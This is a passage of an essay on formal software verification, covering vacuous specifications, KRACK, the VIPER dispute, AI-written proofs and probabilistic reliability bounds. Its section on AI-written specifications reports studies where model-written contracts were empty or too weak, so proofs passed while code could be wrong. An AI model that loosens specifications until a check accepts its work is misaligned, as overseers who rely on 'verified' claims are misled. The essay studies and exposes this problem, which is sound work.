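Rushby describes two ways to rule out contradictions. If engineers define each new concept from existing ones, in a logic that checks the definitions, they can't introduce a contradiction. Assumptions about the world usually have to be axioms, but engineers can show that the axioms are consistent by constructing a mathematical example in which all of them are true. No such example exists when the file contains two converters.

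Hardware engineers developed a standard test for vacuous statements. They often use model checking, in which a tool explores every state a design can reach and looks for one that violates the specification. To test whether the rule "every request eventually gets a reply" is vacuous, the tool replaces "gets a reply" with something impossible and runs the check again. If the rule still passes, no request ever occurs in the model, so the first pass gave no information about replies.

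Beer and colleagues at IBM, who introduced this kind of check in the late 1990s, reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings. That rate is high, but it applies to first drafts, and the check itself finds these cases. An inspector can infer little from it about a finished proof, but has reason to ask whether anybody ran the check.

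The word "always" is too strong for some later definitions of vacuity. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes reports that the people verifying a design do not consider every detected vacuity a problem. Some of the broader definitions also take a long time to check, so an engineer may wait hours for a warning of no interest. The paper concentrates on a narrower failure, in which the condition that should trigger the rule never arises, as with the mistyped threshold.

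### The Wi-Fi handshake

A detailed specification can still leave out what matters. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it and the access point exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers proved the handshake secure. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, summarizes this result as showing that the negotiated key stays secret. The protocol that encrypts the data also had a security proof, and for more than a decade nobody found an attack on either.

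Then Vanhoef and his colleague Frank Piessens published KRACK, the key reinstallation attack. It works like this:

1. The phone receives the third message, installs the new key and sends the fourth message. It numbers its encrypted packets from the start, because the encryption is safe only if no number occurs twice with the same key.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point assumes that the third one got lost and sends it again.
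3. The phone installs the same key a second time and starts numbering its packets from the beginning again.
4. Two different packets now have the same key and the same number, so the phone has hidden both with the same stream of random-looking bits. An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can work out the other.

The 2005 theorem is still true, because the attacker never learns the negotiated key from the handshake. But its model didn't include the step in which a phone installs a key, so it couldn't represent a phone installing the same key twice. The encryption proof assumed that packet numbers don't repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake kept that assumption true.

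Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, but in 2018 they found new variants of the attack that got round them, and then proposed better ones. In 2020 *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks. The model includes the handshake, data encryption, a sleep mode and their interactions. It also drops the usual assumption that encryption is perfect, so the attacker can exploit a repeated number. The analysis finds the attacks when the model leaves out the countermeasures, and proves that the keys stay secret when it includes them.

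That first half of the result is a good reason to trust the second. A model in which a known attack can't happen gives no evidence that a patch stops the attack. (Some omissions will remain in any model, and this one was built with KRACK in mind.)

### The VIPER dispute

In the Wi-Fi case, the theorem was about the wrong property. With the VIPER microprocessor, people disagreed about how much of the chip the proof covered.

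Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory, designed the VIPER chip in the 1980s for uses where failure could kill people. The designers described it at several levels. The top level defined what each instruction does, the next divided an instruction into steps, the third described the chip's main blocks, and the lowest described its logic gates. Avra Cohn at Cambridge used a proof assistant to prove that the second level agreed with the first, and completed part of the corresponding proof for the third. The designers checked the gates by a method closer to exhaustive simulation than to proof.

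Publicity for the chip nevertheless presented it as a commercial microprocessor proved to meet its specification. Cohn herself objected to such claims in print, warning that it was dangerous to take "proved" to mean that the design could not fail. Brock and Hunt, who reviewed the work for NASA, concluded that machine-assisted proof had connected some of the levels but that the verification of VIPER was never completed.

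Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to market the chip, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, partly over what it had been told about the proof. The company went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what a seller may call a proof. Part of the disagreement was about the word "proof". In the ordinary sense, a mathematician's convincing argument is a proof, and the laboratory had offered more than that for some levels and less for others.

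The practical error for a buyer is to update on the wrong K. Cohn established that two descriptions near the top agree. A buyer who hears "the chip is proved correct" and updates as if every level agreed will be too confident, even if the chip is flawless. The remedy takes little effort. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name which of its properties have been verified and what the proof takes on trust.

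### Choosing the statement to fit the proof

In the examples so far, engineers made an honest mistake in a specification and then proved that the code met it. In practice, a proof attempt often fails first, and the engineer changes something and tries again. The engineer can make the proof succeed by repairing the code, but also by weakening the specification or adding an assumption.

Adding an assumption to make a proof work is often legitimate. Suppose the controller's proof fails because the code averages two readings and would react late to a sudden jump in temperature. The engineers add the assumption that the coolant never warms by more than five degrees in a cycle. If the physics of the plant supports that assumption, they have found a premise they were already relying on, and writing it down is an improvement. If they chose five degrees because the proof works at five and fails at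 six, they have learned very little about the plant.

A likelihood ratio measures how much this freedom weakens the evidence. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio. Let the hypothesis be that the code does what the owners want. As an invented example, suppose the inspector gives this a credence of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and then hears only that a proof succeeded.

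| How the author works | Proof succeeds if code is right | Proof succeeds if code is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and assumptions fixed in advance | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.993 |
| Author may revise them | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| Author may revise them, and a reviewer catches four in five harmful changes | 0.95 | 0.12 | 7.9 | 0.92 |
| Author revises until some proof succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

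In the last row, a proof was certain to be found, so finding one does not change confidence in the code. That proof is as valid as the one in the first row, but the rows differ in how often wrong code also gets a proof.

The third row shows that an inspector who reads the final specification and can judge it perfectly doesn't need to know how many versions came before. Real reviewers miss things, and they see only the versions for which the proof succeeded, so a subtle weakening is more likely than in a specification picked at random. It therefore helps to ask an author for the failed attempts and to check, in particular, whether the plant's engineers would have agreed to each revision before anyone knew that it made the proof work.

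For a long time, the effort that proofs required limited this problem. seL4's developers spent twenty person-years on theirs. Nobody would do that much work to prove a trivial statement, and a researcher who tried would have lost their reputation. Keles argues that readers who heard that seL4 or CompCert was verified relied on these deterrents, on peer review, and on the experience of people who built on those systems. AI has weakened these safeguards. Keles guesses that it has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, and most of the new proofs have had no such scrutiny.

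### Specifications written by AI

An AI system that writes the code, the specification and the proof can revise all of them hundreds of times in an afternoon. If its only goal is a proof that the prover accepts, the second or fourth row of the table applies. Several groups have measured the results.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier pipeline in which a language model solves a programming problem in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of 164 problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result. For those programs, Dafny had confirmed properties such as termination, but not that the answer was right.

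The example in the pipeline's prompt had no postcondition, and the model copied the pattern, so the missing postconditions don't show that the model was cheating. The mistake was reporting the 99.1 per cent as a rate of verified solutions.

Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline rejects any program without a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Before they added this rule, an internal audit found that about 27 per cent of accepted components had no such postcondition. The rule doesn't check whether the specification is adequate. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only a result of zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the programs that had passed every formal check failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the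 most likely cause, though errors in translating Dafny to Rust would produce the same result.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the specifications directly in *VerusEval*. They collected 13,716 programs that AI systems had written for 762 tasks in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Each program had its own contract, consisting of the conditions on a function's inputs and the guarantees about its output. They checked whether each contract that Verus had accepted was trivial, tested it on examples of right and wrong outputs, and compared it with a reference contract. Only 42.3 per cent passed all three checks without a flag. One function was meant to return the shortest list in a collection. Its contract required the right length but did not require that the list come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it allowed the answer [9].

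The other 57.7 per cent were not necessarily bad. The comparison flags a contract when Verus fails to prove it equivalent to the reference, which can happen even when the two are equivalent. In 84 per cent of the flagged comparisons, Verus failed to prove that the AI's contract demanded no more than the reference, so many of these contracts may have been stricter than the reference rather than looser. Wang and colleagues also picked out 61 references for review and found probable defects in 36. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

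Their data also fit the selection effect. Programs that the verifier accepted tended to have better contracts. Across models and ways of working, however, a higher acceptance rate did not consistently mean more correct contracts. Wang and colleagues point out that a system can look more successful just by writing looser contracts.

Smaller samples suggest that weak specifications are a bigger problem than empty ones when the task does call for a specification. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures of a small model and classed 52.2 per cent of these failures as weak specifications and only 3.5 per cent as trivial. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), people inspected a handful of successful programs for each language and source. They judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated, but the models had been given these specifications with the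 task. None of these percentages can be assumed to hold for a new project, because they depend on what the prompt asked for and models have improved since.

### What one of the proofs for 123 libraries covers

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced a much larger set of AI-written proofs. The summary of Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes them as proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A hurried reader could conclude that the libraries are now secure, much as VIPER's buyers mistook a proof about two descriptions for a proof about a chip.

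The theorems are about fuzz tests, small programs that each feed arbitrary data to one part of a library to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project covered 239 of them. The theorem for one fuzz test is roughly that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The program runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

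That is a strong result, since ordinary fuzzing tries only a tiny fraction of those inputs. It does not extend to functions that the fuzz test never calls, to programs with several threads, or to the same library compiled for the Arm chip in a phone. It also does not generally show that the output is correct. An image library that turned every photograph into a grey square would satisfy the theorem, unless the test contained an assertion about the picture. Where Claude had to repair a bug first, the proof applies only to the repaired code and not to the old version, which some people may still be running.

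The project did well on selection, however. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report by the Russian news site OpenNET, explains that the specifications came from automatically converting existing fuzz tests. Claude could not loosen a specification when a library was hard to verify, so these proofs belong near the first row of the table. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications it failed to prove, which lets outsiders see the failures as well as the successes. OpenNET reports that the failed attempts also led to fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

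The proofs are about compiled code, so they need no premise about the compiler. Keles considers this an advance but still calls the trusted part huge, because somebody has to validate the models of the processor and of Linux.

"Does not crash" is also unusually easy to specify. Google DeepMind tried something harder in November 2026 with the messaging protocol Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that Signal's code keeps messages secret and authenticates their senders, in some cases even after an attacker has stolen keys. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications. Separate agents then wrote the proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.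 People have far less to read as a result, but a condition could easily be missing from 26,000 lines of logic.

### How to test a specification

Engineers can test a specification itself. Rushby recommends trying to prove statements that should follow if the specification is right, and others that should not. For the controller, engineers should be able to prove that some possible input switches the trip output on. With the threshold at 27,850 this proof fails, and they find the typing error in minutes. They can also try to prove that the heat source stays on for ever. If they succeed, something is badly wrong with their axioms.

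Ordinary test cases can also expose a faulty contract without anyone running the program. When Dafny checks code that calls a function, it uses only the function's contract. Suppose a test asserts that the maximum of 5, 3 and 7 is 7. If the contract guarantees only a number of zero or more, Dafny can't prove the assertion, even if the function is correct. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applied this method to 110 programs with AI-written contracts. Weak postconditions consistently made the tests fail, including in cases where Dafny had verified the function. A few contracts instead guaranteed too much or accepted too many inputs, and tests that were supposed to fail helped catch those.

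Engineers can also run a specification if a computer can evaluate it. They could run the controller's specification on a year of recorded temperatures and show the operators every moment when it would have required a shutdown. People who can't read logic can often spot an unnecessary shutdown at once. But examples cover only the situations somebody thought to include. In Wang and colleagues' study, right and wrong sample outputs exposed 23.6 per cent of the accepted contracts as wrong, and Verus could prove only 63.2 per cent of the contracts that passed equivalent to the reference.

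A third method is to plant a fault in the code and check whether the proof fails. If the engineers delete the line that switches the trip output on and the prover still accepts the program, the specification doesn't require a trip. Old bugs work even better than invented ones because they are mistakes people really made. According to a news report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), DeepMind's researchers ran their system on old versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities, and it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified.

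Suppose the inspector has a credence of 0.8 that the controller's specification is right, and the engineers plant ten faults. A right specification would expose all ten, and the inspector thinks a wrong one would have a one-in-four chance of doing so. If the prover rejects all ten faulty programs, the credence rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), or 0.94. The one-in-four estimate is the most disputable of these numbers because it depends on which faults are planted. Ten variations on a missing line test the specification hardly better than one does, and if the specification's author chooses the faults, they will tend to be ones the author already thought to exclude. For example, it seems unlikely that anyone in 2005 would have planted a fault that makes a phone install its key twice.

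The main argument for having somebody else write the specification, or at least a second one, is that whoever wrote the code may specify what the code does instead of what it should do. AI systems make this mistake too. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested whether models could write a specification that matched the requirement when the code did not. They succeeded for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Most of the other attempts produced specifications that were invalid, inconclusive or at odds with the requirement in ways that didn't let the faulty code pass. When a faulty program did pass, the specification was sometimes merely too weak, but usually the code had misled the model, which can't happen if the model never sees the code.

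For the controller, a second engineer could write a specification from the requirement alone, without seeing the code or the first specification. The team would then try to prove the two equivalent and examine every point where the proof fails. The team shouldn't assume that either version is correct, as the faulty references in Wang and colleagues' study show. Both specifications will also share any errors in the requirement. If the requirement omits the case of a failed pump that leaves the water around the thermometer cool, both specifications will omit it too, and the equivalence proof will succeed. Finding that omission takes somebody who knows how the plant can fail.

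## From a proof to a failure rate

A regulator usually wants to know how often a safety system will fail. The limit for each catastrophic fault in an airliner is about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour of flight. Rushby explains this limit by considering a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each of ten subsystems can fail catastrophically in ten ways, a limit of 10⁻⁹ for each allows about one catastrophe in the life of the fleet. For a nuclear protection system, the limit is usually set per demand, that is, per occasion when the system has to act. Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a protection system that would fail on at most one demand in 10⁷.

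A proof doesn't give a failure rate, since code either meets its specification or doesn't. Software doesn't wear out, but a program still has some probability of failing on a demand, because faulty software fails only when its inputs reach the fault, and inputs vary by chance.

Standards have long dealt with this by prescribing good practice. DO-178B, a guideline for aircraft software, set 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 where it would be "hazardous" and 66 where it would be "catastrophic". The corresponding failure rates are about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby wonders how eight more objectives could reduce the failure rate by a factor of a hundred, and how one more, a stricter measure of test coverage, could reduce it by the same factor again.

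### The probability that software is perfect

Bev Littlewood answers that good practice and proof support a different claim, that the software has no faults. Littlewood (2000) remarks in *The use of proof in diversity arguments* that someone might believe that a system never fails and yet refuse to believe that it fails once in 10⁹ hours. This apparent paradox arises because the two claims need different evidence. Simplicity and a proof can support the claim that there are no faults. Anyone who claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour admits that there are faults, and then needs an impractical amount of evidence that they hardly ever cause a failure.

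Software with no design faults is perfect in the sense introduced earlier. (Broken parts have failure rates of their own, which engineers estimate separately.) The chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand is

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software doesn't fail, so the first product is zero. In the second, P(fails | imperfect) can't exceed 1. Therefore

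P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

The proof left a doubt of 0.05 about the shutdown controller's safety. If that doubt is all about design, the controller's chance of failing on the next demand is at most 0.05.

A failure bound of one in twenty would not satisfy a regulator, but it assumes that an imperfect controller fails on every demand. If tests show that an imperfect controller would fail on at most one demand in 100, the bound drops to one in 2,000.

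The bound looks much better over a long life, because it doesn't get worse with use. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the chance that a system runs without failure for any length of time is at least the probability that it is perfect. Suppose a plant makes two demands a year on its controller for 50 years. A controller with a 0.99 probability of perfection has at least a 0.99 chance of meeting all 100 demands. A controller with a known fault that makes it fail on one demand in 1,000 has a chance of 0.999^100, or about 0.905. On the next demand alone, the faulty controller's chance of failure is 0.001, while the other's could be as high as 0.01. Over the life of the plant, the faulty controller is more than nine times as likely to fail.

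### What testing can and cannot measure

Testers could instead measure the failure rate directly. Rushby considers this feasible down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand, if the testers choose demands with the same probabilities as in real service. A controller that fails on one demand in 10,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of passing 46,000 tests, which would take about a month at a minute each. Ruling out a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ with the same confidence would take 4.6 billion tests, or nearly 9,000 years.

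For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To give even odds on 10⁹ hours, they would have to watch for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that ten copies of a system running side by side, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, would take the same time on average to produce one failure. A single copy would take more than a million years, and one failure is still too little data for a good estimate.

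Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system through 130 failures. The total testing time was 22 times the average wait for the next failure after the 40th failure, and 70 times after the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

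Computers have since become fast enough to simulate far more tests. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers is right. They also deny ever having set 10⁻⁴ as a general limit. A protection system with a few lines of code and a national air traffic control system plainly don't have the same limit.

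It is also hard to establish perfection by testing, because a perfect program and one that fails once in 10¹² demands will pass the same tests. Zhao and colleagues found that if an assessor states only a few modest beliefs in advance, and the rest are filled in as pessimistically as possible, even an endless run of successes may not raise confidence in perfection. They suggest claiming "quasi-perfection" instead, which means that the software may fail, but so rarely that it probably never will in service. For the plant with 100 demands in its lifetime, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand gives a 99 per cent chance of no failures. Testing can support that claim, which is almost as useful to the plant's owners as perfection.

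### A backup that may be perfect

At Sizewell B, either of two separate systems can shut the reactor down. The main one has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought it could plausibly be called perfect, and its target was one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

The two systems' failures tend to coincide because some demands are hard for both, so multiplying their failure probabilities underestimates how often they fail together. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying these probabilities gives a joint failure on one demand in a million. But if the systems fail independently of each other on the hard demands, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000.

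Littlewood avoids this by replacing the backup's failure rate with q, the probability that the backup is imperfect. Let f be the probability that the main system fails on a demand.

1. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect backup never fails, so this can happen only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect.
3. To be safe, assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.
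4. The backup either has a fault or has none, whatever the demand. So for given values of f and q, a failure of the main system on this demand says nothing about whether the backup is perfect.

Therefore, P(both fail) ≤ f × q. If f is 10⁻³ and q is 10⁻⁴, this bound is 10⁻⁷, the figure required for Sizewell B. Hard demands no longer invalidate the multiplication, because step 3 already assumes that an imperfect backup fails on every demand that defeats the main system.

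Littlewood and Rushby (2012) stress in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the argument needs a perfect backup, not just one that has been proved correct. A proof is only evidence that q is small.

Assessors also don't know f and q. They have beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If the main system fails in a test because its engineers misunderstood the plant, an assessor should worry that the backup's engineers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability s for faults that the two systems share, and assume that such a fault makes both fail every time:

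P(both fail) ≤ s + (1 − s) × f × q

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for s, 10⁻³ for f and 10⁻² for q, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A much better proof, with q at 10⁻⁴, would lower this only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. British guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends against claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for shared faults, so under this formula no proof of the backup could bring the result for the pair down to 10⁻⁷. They think the true probability of a shared fault might be as low as 10⁻⁷, but they use 10⁻⁵ because it also has to cover any links between the assessor's beliefs.

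Another method, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, doesn't need s. The assessor multiplies the bounds on f and q and adds the doubts about them. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that f is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 per cent confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85 per cent confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁸. This holds however the two beliefs are linked, but it leaves a 15 per cent chance for which the assessor has claimed no bound on the failure rate.

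Shared faults do happen. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the system put the one it judged healthier in charge, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the aircraft suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer had disabled both the pumps and the warning. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

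Suppose the plant's owners install their small proven controller as a backup to a complex one that fails on one demand in 1,000. With q at 0.05, the pair fails on at most one demand in 20,000, so even a proof with rather doubtful premises could make the plant twenty times safer. But much of that 0.05 was doubt about the requirement and the thermometer. If both controllers read the same thermometer and follow the same requirement, this doubt belongs in s, which the multiplication doesn't reduce. Giving the backup its own thermometer, or better still a sensor that measures something else, such as pressure, may improve safety more than the proof does.

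A backup can also act when it shouldn't. In 1997, an American Airlines A300 was stalling and rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. The designers of a monitor on the plane had considered this roll rate impossible, so the monitor treated the data as faulty and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays. Littlewood and Rushby observe that the monitor did not fail, since it did what its designers had required. A proof that its code met those requirements would not have prevented the reset.

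### Rushby's budget and the record

In 2009 Rushby considered a pair of systems in which f was 10⁻⁴, based on tests. He wanted a similar figure for q, which would bring the figure for the pair to 10⁻⁸. He divided the figure for q among three things that can go wrong with a proof, which he ranked by importance from personal experience.

| What can go wrong | Rushby's figure | Cases in verified systems |
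|---|---|---|
| The formal statements are wrong | 10⁻⁴ | Specifications of IronFleet, Chapar and the HACL\* library |
| The analysis has gaps | 10⁻⁴ | Shim layers of Verdi and Chapar, cache handling in seL4, unproved stages of CompCert |
| The prover accepts a false theorem | 10⁻⁵ or less | None known in seL4 or CompCert |

Rushby's figures add up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the budget, but he meant them only as orders of magnitude. It matters more that he leaves out wrong requirements, which he thinks are the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems. He excludes them because a simple backup takes its requirements straight from the safety case, so an error there would discredit much more than the software. This is reasonable as long as someone counts them elsewhere. In the formula for two systems, they belong in s.

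By Rushby's figures, about one proven system in 5,000 should turn out to be imperfect, but the record of verified systems is much worse. All five systems examined earlier (seL4, CompCert, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) had at least one false premise, and in all but IronFleet a false premise could make the real system misbehave.

This doesn't refute Rushby, who had much smaller programs in mind. A page of code that reads one thermometer has no network, no disk and hardly any shim layer. But the record doesn't support 10⁻⁴ either, and it has too few systems to do so. By the rule used earlier to estimate success from past projects, after n successes and no failures the next project has a 1/(n + 2) chance of failing. An assessor would need to know of about 10,000 similar backups, all perfect, to reach 10⁻⁴ this way. Huang and colleagues' survey of verified software in real use found little more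 than thirty systems of any kind. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

So the evidence has to come from checks on the particular program. Rushby relies on tests of the specification like those described earlier. In that example, the test with ten planted faults quadrupled the odds that the specification was right. Reducing the doubt from 0.2 to 10⁻⁴ would take six independent rounds of that strength. Such independence is hard to achieve when the people involved may all have overlooked the same failed pump. Littlewood and Rushby were more cautious in 2012. They thought values of q from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, used 10⁻² in their example, and admitted that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. For a very simple controller, 10⁻² seems ambitious but not absurd.

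The record also suggests a different order of hazards from Rushby's. Eleven of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in shim layers, and most of the known faults in seL4 and CompCert were in code or hardware that the proofs didn't cover. Gaps therefore seem to cause more trouble than wrong formal statements, at least in large systems. Part of the difference may come from how people look for bugs, since running a program exposes a crash in a shim layer more easily than a missing line in a specification. Rushby's order is probably right for a tiny controller with few gaps.

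### Can anyone trust the prover?

Rushby put the prover last because, although all the major ones had contained flaws, he knew of no false claim that had "escaped" and been used elsewhere. He also saw good ways to reduce the risk. One is to give the prover a very small kernel. The proof assistant HOL Light has a kernel of about 400 lines, which has been proved sound using a strengthened version of HOL Light. The strengthening is needed because, by a theorem of Gödel's, a sound prover of this kind can't prove its own soundness. Another way is to check the finished proof with several programs written by different people.

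Critical bugs still turn up in Coq every year, and a bug was found in Lean's kernel in 2026. So 10⁻⁵ would be far too low as the probability that a major prover contains any soundness bug.

Rushby's figure of 10⁻⁵ is for a much less likely event, that such a bug has let through a false theorem about this particular program. An honest team would have to prove the false theorem by accident and not notice. None of the case studies contains an example, which supports ranking this hazard last, as Rushby does. But they can't confirm the figure itself, which has no more data behind it than his other figures.

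The software around a kernel is less reliable than the kernel itself. IronFleet's build tool, for example, reported success after the prover had crashed. The ranking also covers only accidental errors. An attacker, or a program that keeps trying proofs until the checker accepts one, is more likely than an honest user to hit a kernel bug.

### Fetzer's objection and the size of the gap

Rushby's budget assumes that we can quantify the doubt about whether a proof holds for a physical machine. In *Program verification*, Fetzer argued that deduction can't prove anything about a physical machine, which would rule out quantifying that doubt. He concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs do is not possible even in theory.

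Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies much as Barwise does, citing E = mc² as a theorem with dramatic real-world consequences. He thinks the objection works only against someone who believes verification makes testing unnecessary, and the people who verify software don't believe that. Gerwin Klein told him that the seL4 team still tests the code that the proof assumes is correct, the unverified configurations, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface does what users expect.

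Testing can't close the gap completely, though, because software that passes its tests can still fail in conditions that weren't tested. A driver who takes a car round the block can predict fairly well how it will behave on a steep hill, whereas Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised a related difficulty that is harder to answer than Fetzer's. Barwise had compared people who prove programs correct to bridge-builders, but a bridge-builder who doubts the wind model can add steel. Software has no general equivalent, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

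The difficulty is smaller than it looks for the shutdown controller, because the proof covers the logic of the code, where engineers can't add a safety margin. They can add margins to the physical parts. If the controller trips at 490 kelvin instead of 500.3, a thermometer that reads ten degrees low no longer endangers the plant. The margin raises r, the chance that the plant is safe even if a premise is false. Its only drawback is some unnecessary shutdowns.

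In his reply to Fetzer, Rushby concedes that the hazards on his list are very similar to the ones Fetzer complained about. He says most researchers were unmoved by the complaint because they already knew about the hazards. He thinks engineers should reduce the hazards until the remaining risk is one that people are prepared to accept, rather than ignore them or make heroic efforts to eliminate them.

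This seems the right answer, even if Rushby's figures are optimistic. Fetzer's argument applies equally to a one-page controller and an air traffic control system. It shows that q is never zero, but it doesn't help decide whether q is nearer to 0.5 or to 0.0001.

### When a tiny risk depends on a fallible argument

Once people accept such numbers, they can produce very small ones with little effort. Multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻⁴ takes a moment, and the answer looks like a measurement. The decomposition by Ord and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows why nobody should take it at face value. With X for a catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument about its probability, it is

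P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

An expert's report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁹. The reader thinks the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The risk is then just over 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

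Littlewood's step from a proof to a failure rate uses the same equation, with imperfect software in place of a flawed argument. Littlewood can assume the worst, that imperfect software always fails, because a bound of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ on the probability of failure is still useful for a shutdown system. Such a bound would be useless for a risk to the Earth, so there we have to estimate somehow the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

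One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Journals in a large medical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most flawed papers are never retracted. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 per cent of its statistical results, and audits of working spreadsheets found errors in about 88 per cent. None of these figures comes from safety reports, whose authors presumably take more care, and many of the errors were trivial. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that only one argument in a billion has a serious flaw.

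The report on the Brookhaven collider illustrates this. One fear was that collisions might create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent.

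Ord and colleagues say that this would easily overshadow the estimate. Strictly, that depends on P(X | not-A), the chance of disaster if the analysis is wrong. An error in the analysis would not itself create strangelets, and the extra risk exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁹ only if that chance is more than about one in 1.5 million. Showing that it is lower would be hard without another argument, which might also contain errors.

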